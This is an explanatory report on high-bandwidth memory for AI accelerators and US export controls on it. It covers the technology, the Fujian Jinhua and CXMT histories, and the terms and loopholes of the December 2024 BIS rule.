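# US export controls on high-bandwidth memory and China's effort to make its own

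## What high-bandwidth memory is and why AI accelerators need it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits right beside the processor in nearly every leading AI accelerator, a processor package built to train and run AI models. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and connect the stack to the processor through a very wide link, so that data moves far faster than it could from ordinary memory on a circuit board. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make almost all HBM. In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China, whose own memory makers had only just begun to produce an old generation of it. China's output of AI accelerators has since depended heavily on how much HBM its firms had stockpiled, how much they could still get from abroad, and how quickly they could learn to make their own.

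HBM addresses a problem that predates the AI boom. Processor speeds rose much faster than memory speeds, and in 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named the resulting bottleneck the "memory wall". *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) traces the response to the chip designer AMD, which started work on stacked memory in the mid-2000s. AMD's partner, SK Hynix, produced the first HBM chip in 2013. HBM went into a graphics processor for video games in 2015, and Nvidia put it in a data-centre processor in 2016. For a long time few customers wanted it. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small, according to Wang's December 2024 analysis, *Export Controls and HBM*. Wang thinks Chinese memory makers passed over HBM for the same reason, and attributes their late start more to underinvestment than to export controls.

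### How a stack works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A factory prints many DRAM circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. A standard memory module holds these dies in separate packages on a circuit board, while HBM stacks them, usually eight or twelve high, on a base die that passes data between the memory and the processor.

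To connect the layers, the manufacturer makes thousands of fine holes through each thinned die and fills them with metal. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power, commands and data. Tiny solder bumps join the TSVs of one die to those of the next. When Samsung (2016) began mass production of HBM2, the second generation, its stack had four DRAM dies on a base die, and each DRAM die had more than 5,000 TSVs. That was over 36 times as many as in a die for Samsung's stacked server memory at the time.

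All this wiring buys width. The bandwidth of a stack, meaning the amount of data it can deliver each second, follows from two numbers:

bandwidth (GB/s) = interface width (bits) × data rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

SK Hynix (2020) calculated the bandwidth of its HBM2E by multiplying 1,024 data pins by 3.6 gigabits per second each, which gives 3,686.4 gigabits per second, or 460.8 gigabytes per second after dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. The bandwidth comes from the number of pins, which are not especially fast individually. Samsung compared its HBM2 with GDDR5, the usual graphics memory of the time. A GDDR5 chip had 32 pins running at 9 Gb/s each and delivered 36 GB/s, while an HBM2 stack had 1,024 pins running at only 2 Gb/s each and delivered 256 GB/s.

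An ordinary circuit board can't fit so many wires in so small a space. Chipmakers therefore place the HBM stacks and the logic die, the silicon that does the computing, side by side on an interposer, usually a flat piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At 1,024 data connections per stack, the eight stacks have 8,192, not counting power and control lines. The assembly work is called advanced packaging. According to Wang, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had about 90% of the world's capacity for the leading version of it in late 2024.

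HBM is thus a separate product until a late stage of manufacture. A memory company finishes and tests the stack, then ships it to another company, often in another country, which joins it to a logic die. This separation lets a government restrict HBM without restricting other chips, as Grunewald and Akula point out. It also lets a buyer who expects a restriction stockpile stacks for later use. HBM is valuable enough to be worth stockpiling. Wang put it at about half of the total cost of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that began shipping in 2022.

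### The generations from HBM2 to HBM4

Much of the argument about China depends on which generation of HBM a company can buy or make. Most of the figures below come from manufacturers' announcements, including SK Hynix's for HBM3 and Samsung's (2026) for HBM4. The speed for HBM3E comes from Shilov (2024), *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E*, and the capacity from SK Hynix (2024).

| Generation | Interface width (bits) | Data rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) | First volume production |
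|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 256 | 4, later 8 | January 2016 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 16 | By July 2020 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16 or 24 | June 2022 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,178 | 24 or 36 | Early 2024 |
| HBM4 (Samsung's first product) | 2,048 | 11.7 | about 3,000 | 24 to 36 | February 2026 |

Release dates need some care because companies often claim to be first. SK Hynix started full production of HBM2E in July 2020, but Smith (2020), in *SK Hynix*, noted that Samsung had shipped its version earlier. Speeds also vary between products of the same generation. The industry body JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, which provides for 8 Gb/s per pin and about 2,000 GB/s per stack. Samsung's HBM4 product runs well above that, with a stated maximum of 13 Gb/s per pin, or 3,300 GB/s per stack.

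From HBM2 to HBM3E, the interface stayed at 1,024 bits, and nearly all the extra bandwidth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubles the width, which requires twice as many data connections across the interposer, as ServeTheHome described in its coverage of Micron's designs. The wider interface also creates more heat to remove. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 on a 4-nanometre process, which chipmakers otherwise use for advanced processors. A company trying to catch up at HBM4 therefore needs expertise beyond memory manufacturing.

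### Why writing an answer depends on memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores its knowledge in billions of numbers called weights. Running the model has two stages that put very different loads on the hardware.

In the first stage, prefill, the accelerator reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the accelerator can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to them all. In the second stage, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user the accelerator has to fetch the weights again for every token.

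Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, so that a chip must read 70 GB per token. Take two chips with memory bandwidths of 1.6 and 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), which are the figures for the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950. Dividing bandwidth by 70 GB gives the ceiling on decode for a single stream:

- at 1.6 TB/s, 1,600 ÷ 70, or about 23 tokens per second
- at 4 TB/s, 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 tokens per second

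Computing speed has little effect on how fast the chip generates a token. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 140 billion in all. Epoch AI lists the faster-memory version of the Ascend 950 at one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and the slower-memory version has the same logic dies. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.14 milliseconds, while reading the weights at 1.6 TB/s takes 44 milliseconds, so the logic dies are idle nearly all the time.

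Prefill depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,000 times as much arithmetic as a single token, which takes about 280 milliseconds, but the chip can still read the weights just once. It makes little difference whether that read takes 44 milliseconds or 18, because the arithmetic takes much longer. A chip with slow memory can therefore be quite good at prefill but poor at decode.

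Companies that serve many users reduce this problem by batching, or generating many answers at the same time. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write one token for each user in the batch. With 32 users, the 1.6 TB/s chip still gives each at most 23 tokens per second, but its total output rises from 23 to about 730 tokens per second. Without other constraints, the operator could keep adding users until arithmetic became the limit, at a batch of roughly 310 on the chip with slower memory and 125 on the chip with faster memory.

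Memory still limits the chip's output, because the chip keeps a store of intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, and has to read it for every new token. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the 4 TB/s version of the Ascend 950, which has 144 GB of memory, has room for 74 users after the weights. Reading the full memory takes 36 milliseconds, so the chip writes at most about 2,050 tokens per second, less than a third of what its arithmetic would allow. The 1.6 TB/s version has identical logic dies but 128 GB of memory, which leaves room for 58 users. Reading its full memory takes 80 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 725 tokens per second.

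These figures are upper limits for a hypothetical case. Real caches can be much smaller or larger than 1 GB depending on the model and the length of the conversation, operators often spread a model over many chips, and no chip sustains its peak rates. In general, though, batching reduces the bandwidth needed per user, while long conversations increase the need for both bandwidth and capacity. Better logic dies are a poor substitute for HBM in an accelerator that has to do decode.

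### The companies

SK Hynix has led the HBM market through most of the AI boom. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung had 33% and Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung had 15%.

Samsung may have moved ahead since. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported a Bernstein estimate that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein estimated sales indirectly, from South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company has its plants. In November, Park (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reported that a Counterpoint director still expected Samsung to take the lead only in 2027. Grunewald and Akula put the three companies'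 combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%.

China's main contender is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. CXMT is new to HBM but already a serious competitor in ordinary DRAM. Park, citing Counterpoint, put its share of world revenue in that market at 9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier and fourth behind the same three companies.

The most important Chinese customer for HBM is Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, which designs the Ascend accelerators. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei, but Epoch AI notes that many of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC.

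### The terms of US export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls that apply to HBM. It decides what needs a licence in two main ways. A control-list entry describes a type of product by its technical properties, and sellers need a licence to ship anything that fits the description to certain countries. The Entity List names organisations, and sellers need a licence, which is hard to obtain, to send them goods that fall under US rules. A foreign direct product rule extends those rules to goods made outside the United States with American technology or software, and in some versions to goods that merely contain a chip made that way. Without such a rule, a US restriction on HBM would do little to restrict the stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea and sell directly to China.

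## The 2018 cutoff of Fujian Jinhua and the rise of CXMT, 2016 to 2023

BIS used the Entity List to halt a Chinese DRAM maker, Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit, six years before it restricted HBM. China needed a DRAM industry before it could make HBM, and in early 2016 it had no DRAM technology of its own. Two state-backed companies, Jinhua and CXMT, set out that year to change this. Jinhua had all but stopped work by early 2019, after the United States cut it off from its suppliers. CXMT started production later that year and has kept growing. Jinhua is the obvious precedent for anyone who wants to cut CXMT off too, so it matters why the cutoff worked.

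### Micron's complaint and the Entity List decision

Jinhua had a lot of state money but no way to make DRAM. *China's semiconductor catch-up efforts dealt blow by US sanction* (Dai) put the cost of its factory in the south-eastern city of Jinjiang at $5.65 billion. In May 2016, Jinhua signed a technology agreement with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, according to Caixin Global's *Taiwan Chipmaker Halts Partnership With Mainland Peer Under US Ban* (2018). Jinhua would pay UMC to supply a DRAM process for mass production, and the two companies would share the technology.

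UMC made logic chips and had no DRAM business either, so it hired people from Micron. The US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) summarises the indictment, which centres on Chen Zhengkun. Chen ran a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan until July 2015, then moved to UMC, arranged the deal with Jinhua and later became Jinhua's president. Two engineers followed Chen from the subsidiary to UMC, and prosecutors alleged that one of them had downloaded more than 900 confidential Micron files before leaving.

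Micron sued in California in December 2017. UMC sued Micron for patent infringement in China the next year, and WorldECR (2018) reported that the Chinese countersuit led to a block on Micron's sales there.

On October 29, 2018, the US Commerce Department announced that it would add Jinhua to the Entity List the next day. Its reasoning was partly commercial. Jinhua was about to add a lot of DRAM capacity, probably with US-origin technology, and the department argued in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) that this threatened the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory for military systems. In practice that meant Micron, the only DRAM manufacturer based in the United States. Douglas Jacobson, a trade lawyer quoted in DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*, called the move unprecedented.

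The listing covered every item subject to US export rules, with no exceptions and a presumption that BIS would refuse any licence. On November 1 the Justice Department unsealed the indictment of Jinhua, UMC, Chen and the two engineers, which a grand jury had returned in September. UMC replied that the charges were virtually the same as those in Micron's civil complaint, according to Evertiq's *UMC charged alongside Fujian Jinhua; issues statement* (2018).

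### Why Jinhua stopped so quickly

Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) is the best account of what happened inside the plant, though it relied largely on unnamed employees and others close to the company. Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that could make 5,000 wafers a month. The company was within months of a deadline to begin full-scale production of about 60,000 a month.

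Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement. Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto wafers, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. Jinhua's managers told workers that the company could always find non-American suppliers. The Chinese toolmaker Naura kept shipping, but Jinhua had no ready replacement for ASML.

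UMC suspended its work for Jinhua on October 31. By January 2019 it was moving about 140 of the project's 300 engineers to other work, according to Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture*. Soon afterwards Silicon UK, citing the Financial Times, reported in *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* that more than 200 engineers had gone home to Taiwan and that production would stop by March because imported materials were running out.

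Jinhua lacked the full set of tools and the experienced staff of a factory in full production. It had only a pilot line with one-twelfth of its planned capacity, and the suppliers' engineers were still on the factory floor advising its staff on the equipment. It had little to sell while it looked for other suppliers, and it depended on UMC for the manufacturing process.

UMC's exit makes it hard to separate the effect of the Entity List from that of the prosecution. UMC had shares on the New York Stock Exchange and an office in California, and it faced a maximum fine of more than $20 billion if convicted, so it had strong reasons to drop Jinhua whatever BIS did. A listing without the prosecution would probably still have stopped the expansion, because Jinhua could not get the tools, but the pilot line might have lasted longer.

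### The court cases and what Jinhua makes now

UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and agreed to pay $60 million and help prosecute Jinhua. According to the admitted facts in the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*, one engineer used a file of Micron's secrets to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. After UMC's IT department found Micron material on an employee's computer, Chen approved two laptops that IT could not monitor.

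Micron and Jinhua dropped their claims against each other in December 2023, seven months after China barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, found Jinhua not guilty in the US criminal case. Prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report published by Air Freight News.

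By then the ban had been in force for more than five years, and an acquittal does not lift it. Listing a company requires much less proof than convicting it of a crime. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a committee of government departments needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk to US interests. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

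Jinhua survived the cutoff. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) examined one of its recent chips, an 8-gigabit part built on a 25-nanometre process to DDR4, the standard before today's DDR5. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reported an estimate by Citrini Research that Jinhua's Jinjiang factory would have equipment for its first 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, the volume the company was preparing to produce in 2018. Citrini also believes that Beijing is pressing CXMT, which escaped the cutoff, to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua, which could help revive the company.

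### How CXMT got its technology

CXMT also began without a DRAM process of its own. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces the company to a 2016 venture between the chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei, in eastern China. Hefei's investment funds put up 14.4 billion of the first phase's 18 billion yuan. Zhu's existing company designed other kinds of memory chip, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron held DRAM patents accumulated over decades.

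CXMT started from the technology of Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent-licensing firm, bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 for about €30 million. In December 2019 CXMT licensed many of these and agreed to buy others, according to Quarterhill's *WiLAN Subsidiary and CXMT Enter into License and Acquisition Agreements* (2019). CXMT's leaders have also said the company obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

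The most valuable part was a cell design called the buried wordline. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Qimonda sank the transistor's gate into a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface. This reduces the cell's area by a quarter, from 8F² to 6F², where F is the size of the smallest feature a factory can print. The cell also leaks less charge. All three market leaders now use the same basic architecture, so CXMT had inherited a design that could be developed further.

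CXMT needed expertise as well as patents and documents to run a factory. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led early-stage DRAM development at Qimonda, and Ping Er-xuan, who had worked at Micron and Applied Materials. Wang and colleagues think this expertise mattered more than the patents in the long run. CXMT's licences distinguish it from Jinhua, but its use of outside expertise makes the contrast less clear, because South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. CXMT's legal position is still stronger than Jinhua's was, at least in the United States, because it holds licences for much of its original technology and the secrets in the Korean cases belonged to Samsung rather than Micron, the only American DRAM maker.

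In November 2018, two Samsung Securities analysts quoted by Bloomberg wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and Hefei-based CXMT to be forced out of the market. A year later, CXMT was making computer memory on what it called a 19-nanometre process, according to Shilov's *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* (2019).

Jinhua's fall may have helped CXMT. ChinaTechNews' *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026) repeats remarks to Bloomberg by the Taiwanese think tank DSET, which said that Jinhua's fall brought CXMT state and private investment and that the company learned from it to avoid crossing American red lines. That is an outside judgement, but it is consistent with CXMT's care over patents.

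### The 18-nanometre threshold

In October 2022 the United States restricted supplies to all factories in China that made advanced DRAM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the threshold at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the densest repeating pattern on a chip. Suppliers to these factories now needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default if the factory's owner was Chinese. The requirement covered any item subject to US export rules, including ordinary goods with no control-list entry of their own, as JD Supra noted. Americans also needed a licence to support production at these factories.

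The threshold was close to the processes CXMT already used, so the company could not advance far without crossing it. The 19-nanometre label on its first process would put that process just outside the rule. TechPowerUp gives 23 nanometres for the first generation and 18 for the second, which would put the second inside. Such labels don't always measure half-pitch, so they don't establish how BIS would have classified a given plant.

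At first American suppliers treated the rule much as they had treated the Jinhua listing. Lam stopped shipments where it thought the rule required it and pulled its support teams out of Chinese-owned factories, the South China Morning Post reported. Lam expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023. But in April 2023 it said that a "clarification" from the US government would let it sell a few hundred million dollars' worth of tools that it had thought were banned, according to Nellis. KLA also received a clarification and resumed some shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023). Neither report names the customers, so the link to CXMT is only a plausible guess.

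By that autumn the evidence was more direct. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported in *Wafer Wars* that suppliers were due to ship CXMT more than $7 billion of DRAM equipment, more than Micron would spend on the same technology. Lam's revenue from China had doubled in one quarter to $1.67 billion, and Patel and colleagues attributed part of Lam's growth to CXMT.

They also wrote that the strictest controls depended on what a particular factory made, so a buyer could get around the threshold by equipping a plant for older chips and converting it later. They gave CXMT as an example and thought it was already building restricted technology while officials ignored it. Tools for making the TSVs in an HBM stack were still largely uncontrolled.

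CXMT did cross the rule's threshold. According to TechInsights, as cited by Electronics360, it skipped 17 nanometres and went straight to 16. The rule may well have delayed CXMT and raised its costs, but as long as the company stayed off the Entity List, it could keep buying much of what it needed.

### Whether the same cutoff would work on CXMT

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a better example than Jinhua of how a cutoff affects a producer that is already operating. YMTC makes NAND flash memory, which keeps its data without power. In October 2022 Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began or prepared to withdraw their staff from its plants, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks, Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported.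 The United States later put YMTC on the Entity List. Even so, TechInsights subsequently found a YMTC chip in a retail drive and called the chip the world's most advanced 3D NAND memory, the South China Morning Post reported.

American suppliers would probably leave CXMT as fast as they left Jinhua and YMTC, but CXMT would be far better able to continue without them. Wang and colleagues estimate that it had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 53 times that of Jinhua's pilot line. It made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). That is about twice what Jinhua's factory cost. CXMT also runs its own process, so no single partner could withdraw the technology as UMC did.

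Cutting off CXMT would also cost suppliers much more than cutting off Jinhua did. Applied Materials gave a weak sales forecast in 2018 partly because it had lost Jinhua, which had barely started production. The size of CXMT's orders helps explain why the later dispute over whether to list it has been so hard to settle.

CXMT may still prove less resilient than YMTC. DRAM needs more advanced lithography than NAND does, and Chinese toolmakers have yet to deliver a commercial immersion scanner, the lithography machine CXMT would need most. CXMT is building new factories near Shanghai and Hefei, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30 percent DRAM memory market share by 2030* describes its expansion as dependent on access to advanced tools. These unfinished plants resemble Jinhua in 2018 far more than CXMT's working lines do. A full cutoff would affect these plants first, while the existing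 lines could probably run until spare parts became a problem.

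## The December 2024 rule on HBM sales

Until December 2024, US controls covered the tools for making advanced DRAM and the most powerful finished accelerators, but not HBM itself. A Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List could order HBM stacks from Samsung as it would any other memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this on December 2, 2024, with a rule titled *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule deals mostly with manufacturing equipment, but it also adds a control-list entry for HBM, requires a licence for certain destinations and provides a narrow exception.

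BIS cited the memory bottleneck in AI chips and noted that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM. It wanted to slow China's efforts to produce these chips. BIS also repeated the broader concerns behind its earlier chip controls, that advanced AI could help China's military and intelligence services, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

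### How entry 3A090.c defines HBM

Entry 3A090 of the control list already covered advanced AI processors, in its paragraphs a and b. BIS added paragraph c for HBM with a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)

The area is the stack's footprint, so height does not affect density. A 12-high stack holds more data than an 8-high stack, but the two have the same density if their bandwidth and footprint are the same. The test does not measure capacity, although capacity matters a great deal to a company serving many users at once.

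BIS chose density because a limit on the bandwidth of each stack would be easy to evade. If the limit were 200 GB/s, a manufacturer could replace a 256 GB/s stack with two half-size stacks of 128 GB/s each, which would fit into the same space in an accelerator. Each small stack would be under the limit but have the same density as the original. BIS thought this kind of substitution would cost little.

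The threshold is far above the bandwidth density of ordinary memory. To reach the threshold, a GDDR5 graphics memory chip that delivers 36 GB/s would have to fit into 18 square millimetres, and real GDDR5 packages are several times larger. Any DRAM chip above the threshold counts as HBM under the entry, even if it doesn't follow JEDEC's standards.

If a stack is inside a package, the exporter has to use the area of the package. An HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 GB/s would therefore no longer exceed the threshold in a package of 128 square millimetres, which is little more than 11 millimetres on a side. The buyer would still have to get the stack out undamaged and mount it on an interposer, so this workaround is probably less useful than it looks. BIS anticipated a related workaround by keeping HBM under the entry when it is permanently attached to a logic chip that works as its control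 interface.

### Which generations exceed the threshold

Accounts differ on which HBM the rule covers. Law firms have said it covers all HBM then in production, while the research firm SemiAnalysis has said it covers only HBM more advanced than HBM2E. The difference matters because HBM2E is good enough for a useful accelerator.

The law firms are right. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the threshold, and the arithmetic supports this. The table uses the manufacturers' bandwidths for each generation and a footprint of about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres for HBM2. The footprints for HBM2E and HBM3 are rougher, at about 10 by 11 and 11 by 11 millimetres.

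| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Footprint (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Footprint at which density would fall to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 |

Small errors in the footprints would not change the result. An HBM2E stack would need about twice its actual footprint to fall to the threshold, and an HBM3 stack more than three times. HBM2 is closest to the threshold, but even a slow version with 1.6 Gb/s pins would deliver 205 GB/s, or 2.2 GB/s per square millimetre.

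The licence exception might explain the confusion. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), an official notice to exporters, said it was for certain less advanced HBM, which could suggest that older generations could be exported freely to China. But the exception applies only to HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, and HBM2E also exceeds that limit. Of the three generations in the table, only HBM2 could qualify, and only under strict conditions.

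### Which sales need a licence

A company needs a licence to send HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). China is in this group, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The requirement covers direct sales, re-exports from third countries and transfers within China.

A separate provision requires a licence, wherever the HBM is delivered, when the seller knows that it is for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would need a licence, for example.

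BIS presumes approval of licence applications when the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as with an American or South Korean firm that has a plant in China. It presumes denial for all other buyers. In practice this is close to a ban on sales to Chinese companies, though BIS can still grant a licence.

The licence requirement for HBM covers fewer countries than the one for AI processors. At the time, paragraphs a and b of the entry, which cover the processors, also required licences for many countries outside D:5, because BIS worried that processors would pass through them to China. HBM can go to those countries without a licence if the buyer isn't Chinese and no other restriction applies. Re-exporting the stacks to China would require a licence, but BIS would have no application to review before the first export.

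The licence requirement also covers software and technology for developing or producing HBM, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by sending China its production know-how instead of the stacks. BIS exempted "deemed exports", which occur when a company releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Micron, for example, doesn't need a licence under this provision to let a Chinese engineer in Idaho work on HBM.

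### How the rule reaches HBM made in South Korea

To reach the stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make, BIS used its existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which it had introduced in October 2022. The rule can apply to a foreign-made chip for either of two reasons:

- The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software.
- A plant made the chip, and the plant or a major component of it is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

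A single essential machine can count as a major component, so the second reason covers HBM from a Korean factory that uses American deposition, etching or inspection tools, even if the memory's design is entirely Korean. BIS thinks practically every chip factory has such tools. When it explained a new foreign direct product rule for equipment in the same document, it wrote that it could presume any integrated circuit had been made with at least one qualifying US tool.

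If a Chinese company orders a Samsung HBM2E stack for delivery to Shanghai, Samsung can't lawfully ship it without a US licence, which it is unlikely to get. The stack falls under US export rules because Samsung made it with American tools and knows that it is going to China. Its density, about 4.2, puts it in entry 3A090.c, which requires a licence for China, and is too high for the exception. BIS reviews applications for the Chinese buyer with a presumption of denial.

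South Korea's government had no formal role in any of these steps. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of the new equipment requirements, but South Korea was not among them. BIS included no comparable exemption for HBM from any country.

### License Exception HBM

Some companies buy HBM for networking equipment and other products that have little to do with advanced AI, and many packaging plants are in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception so that this trade could continue without individual licences. Its *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out the terms.

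The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close allies that includes South Korea, and must not have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix all qualify. The HBM must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. Standard HBM2 is under this limit at 2.8, but if its pins ran at 2.4 Gb/s instead of 2, the same stack would deliver 307 GB/s and slightly exceed the limit at 3.34.

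The company that designed the finished chip has to buy the HBM directly, and the exporter has to ship it straight to the packaging site. BIS ruled out sales to distributors because such sales make it harder to know where the stacks end up. Intermediaries may handle a shipment only if the packaging site has hired them for freight or customs work. The buyer also can't be under other restrictions, which excludes Huawei because it has been on the Entity List since 2019. The packaging can't take place at a facility in China that produces advanced chips.

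The remaining conditions depend on where the packaging site's owner has its headquarters. If the owner is based in the United States, an allied country, or a place in group A:6, which includes Taiwan, the site must confirm in writing to the producer that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the named designer. This applies even if the site is in China.

A Chinese-owned site has to send the finished packages back to the exporter, which counts the stacks before forwarding the packages to the buyer. If the count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must investigate, and it can't forward the packages or send more HBM to that designer or site until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

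Suppose SK Hynix sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a Chinese packaging plant for chips that use four each. If it gets back only 2,450 packages instead of 2,500, 200 stacks are missing, or 2%, and SK Hynix has to find out why. The stacks could have been diverted or could equally have been lost in manufacturing. The exporter counts only the stacks in finished packages, so a plant that scraps 2% of its packages would exceed the limit without doing anything wrong. The check is formally strict, but exporters might soon come to accept yield losses as a routine explanation. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year.

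The exception also requires that the finished chip not exceed the thresholds for AI processors. BIS measures these by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is over the limit, as are some chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, depending on their performance per unit of area. The Ascend 950, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 8,000. Even if Huawei were not on the Entity List, it couldn't use the exception to put HBM2, an older generation of memory, on that chip. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is always acceptable, but it has less than a fifth of the Ascend 950's performance.

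BIS also issued a temporary general licence for HBM. It lets foreign-owned plants in China assemble and test products containing HBM for customers elsewhere, and it allows HBM to go into products that BIS doesn't control as advanced computing items, such as consumer electronics. It expires on December 31, 2026, unless BIS renews it.

### HBM already packaged with a processor

Entry 3A090.c does not cover HBM packaged with a logic chip if the package's dominant function is processing. The exporter must instead classify the package as a processor, using its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The package needs a licence for China if it exceeds the thresholds in 3A090.a or 3A090.b. Otherwise it may not need one, whatever memory it contains.

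BIS restricted loose HBM because a Chinese company can combine it with its own logic dies to make accelerators that the United States can't otherwise control. It excluded HBM already in a finished package because it reasoned that the controls on that package were enough. The exclusion also meant that the rule did not affect sales of weaker foreign accelerators that BIS still allowed, including Nvidia chips with HBM in them.

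This reasoning assumes that the HBM stays in the package. BIS did not set a minimum for the package's processing performance or require that the stacks be hard to remove. A package with a cheap, slow processor and several good HBM stacks could therefore be excluded from the HBM entry and also fall below the processor thresholds. Almost all of its value to a buyer might be in the memory, and this gap in the rule later became a route for HBM into China.

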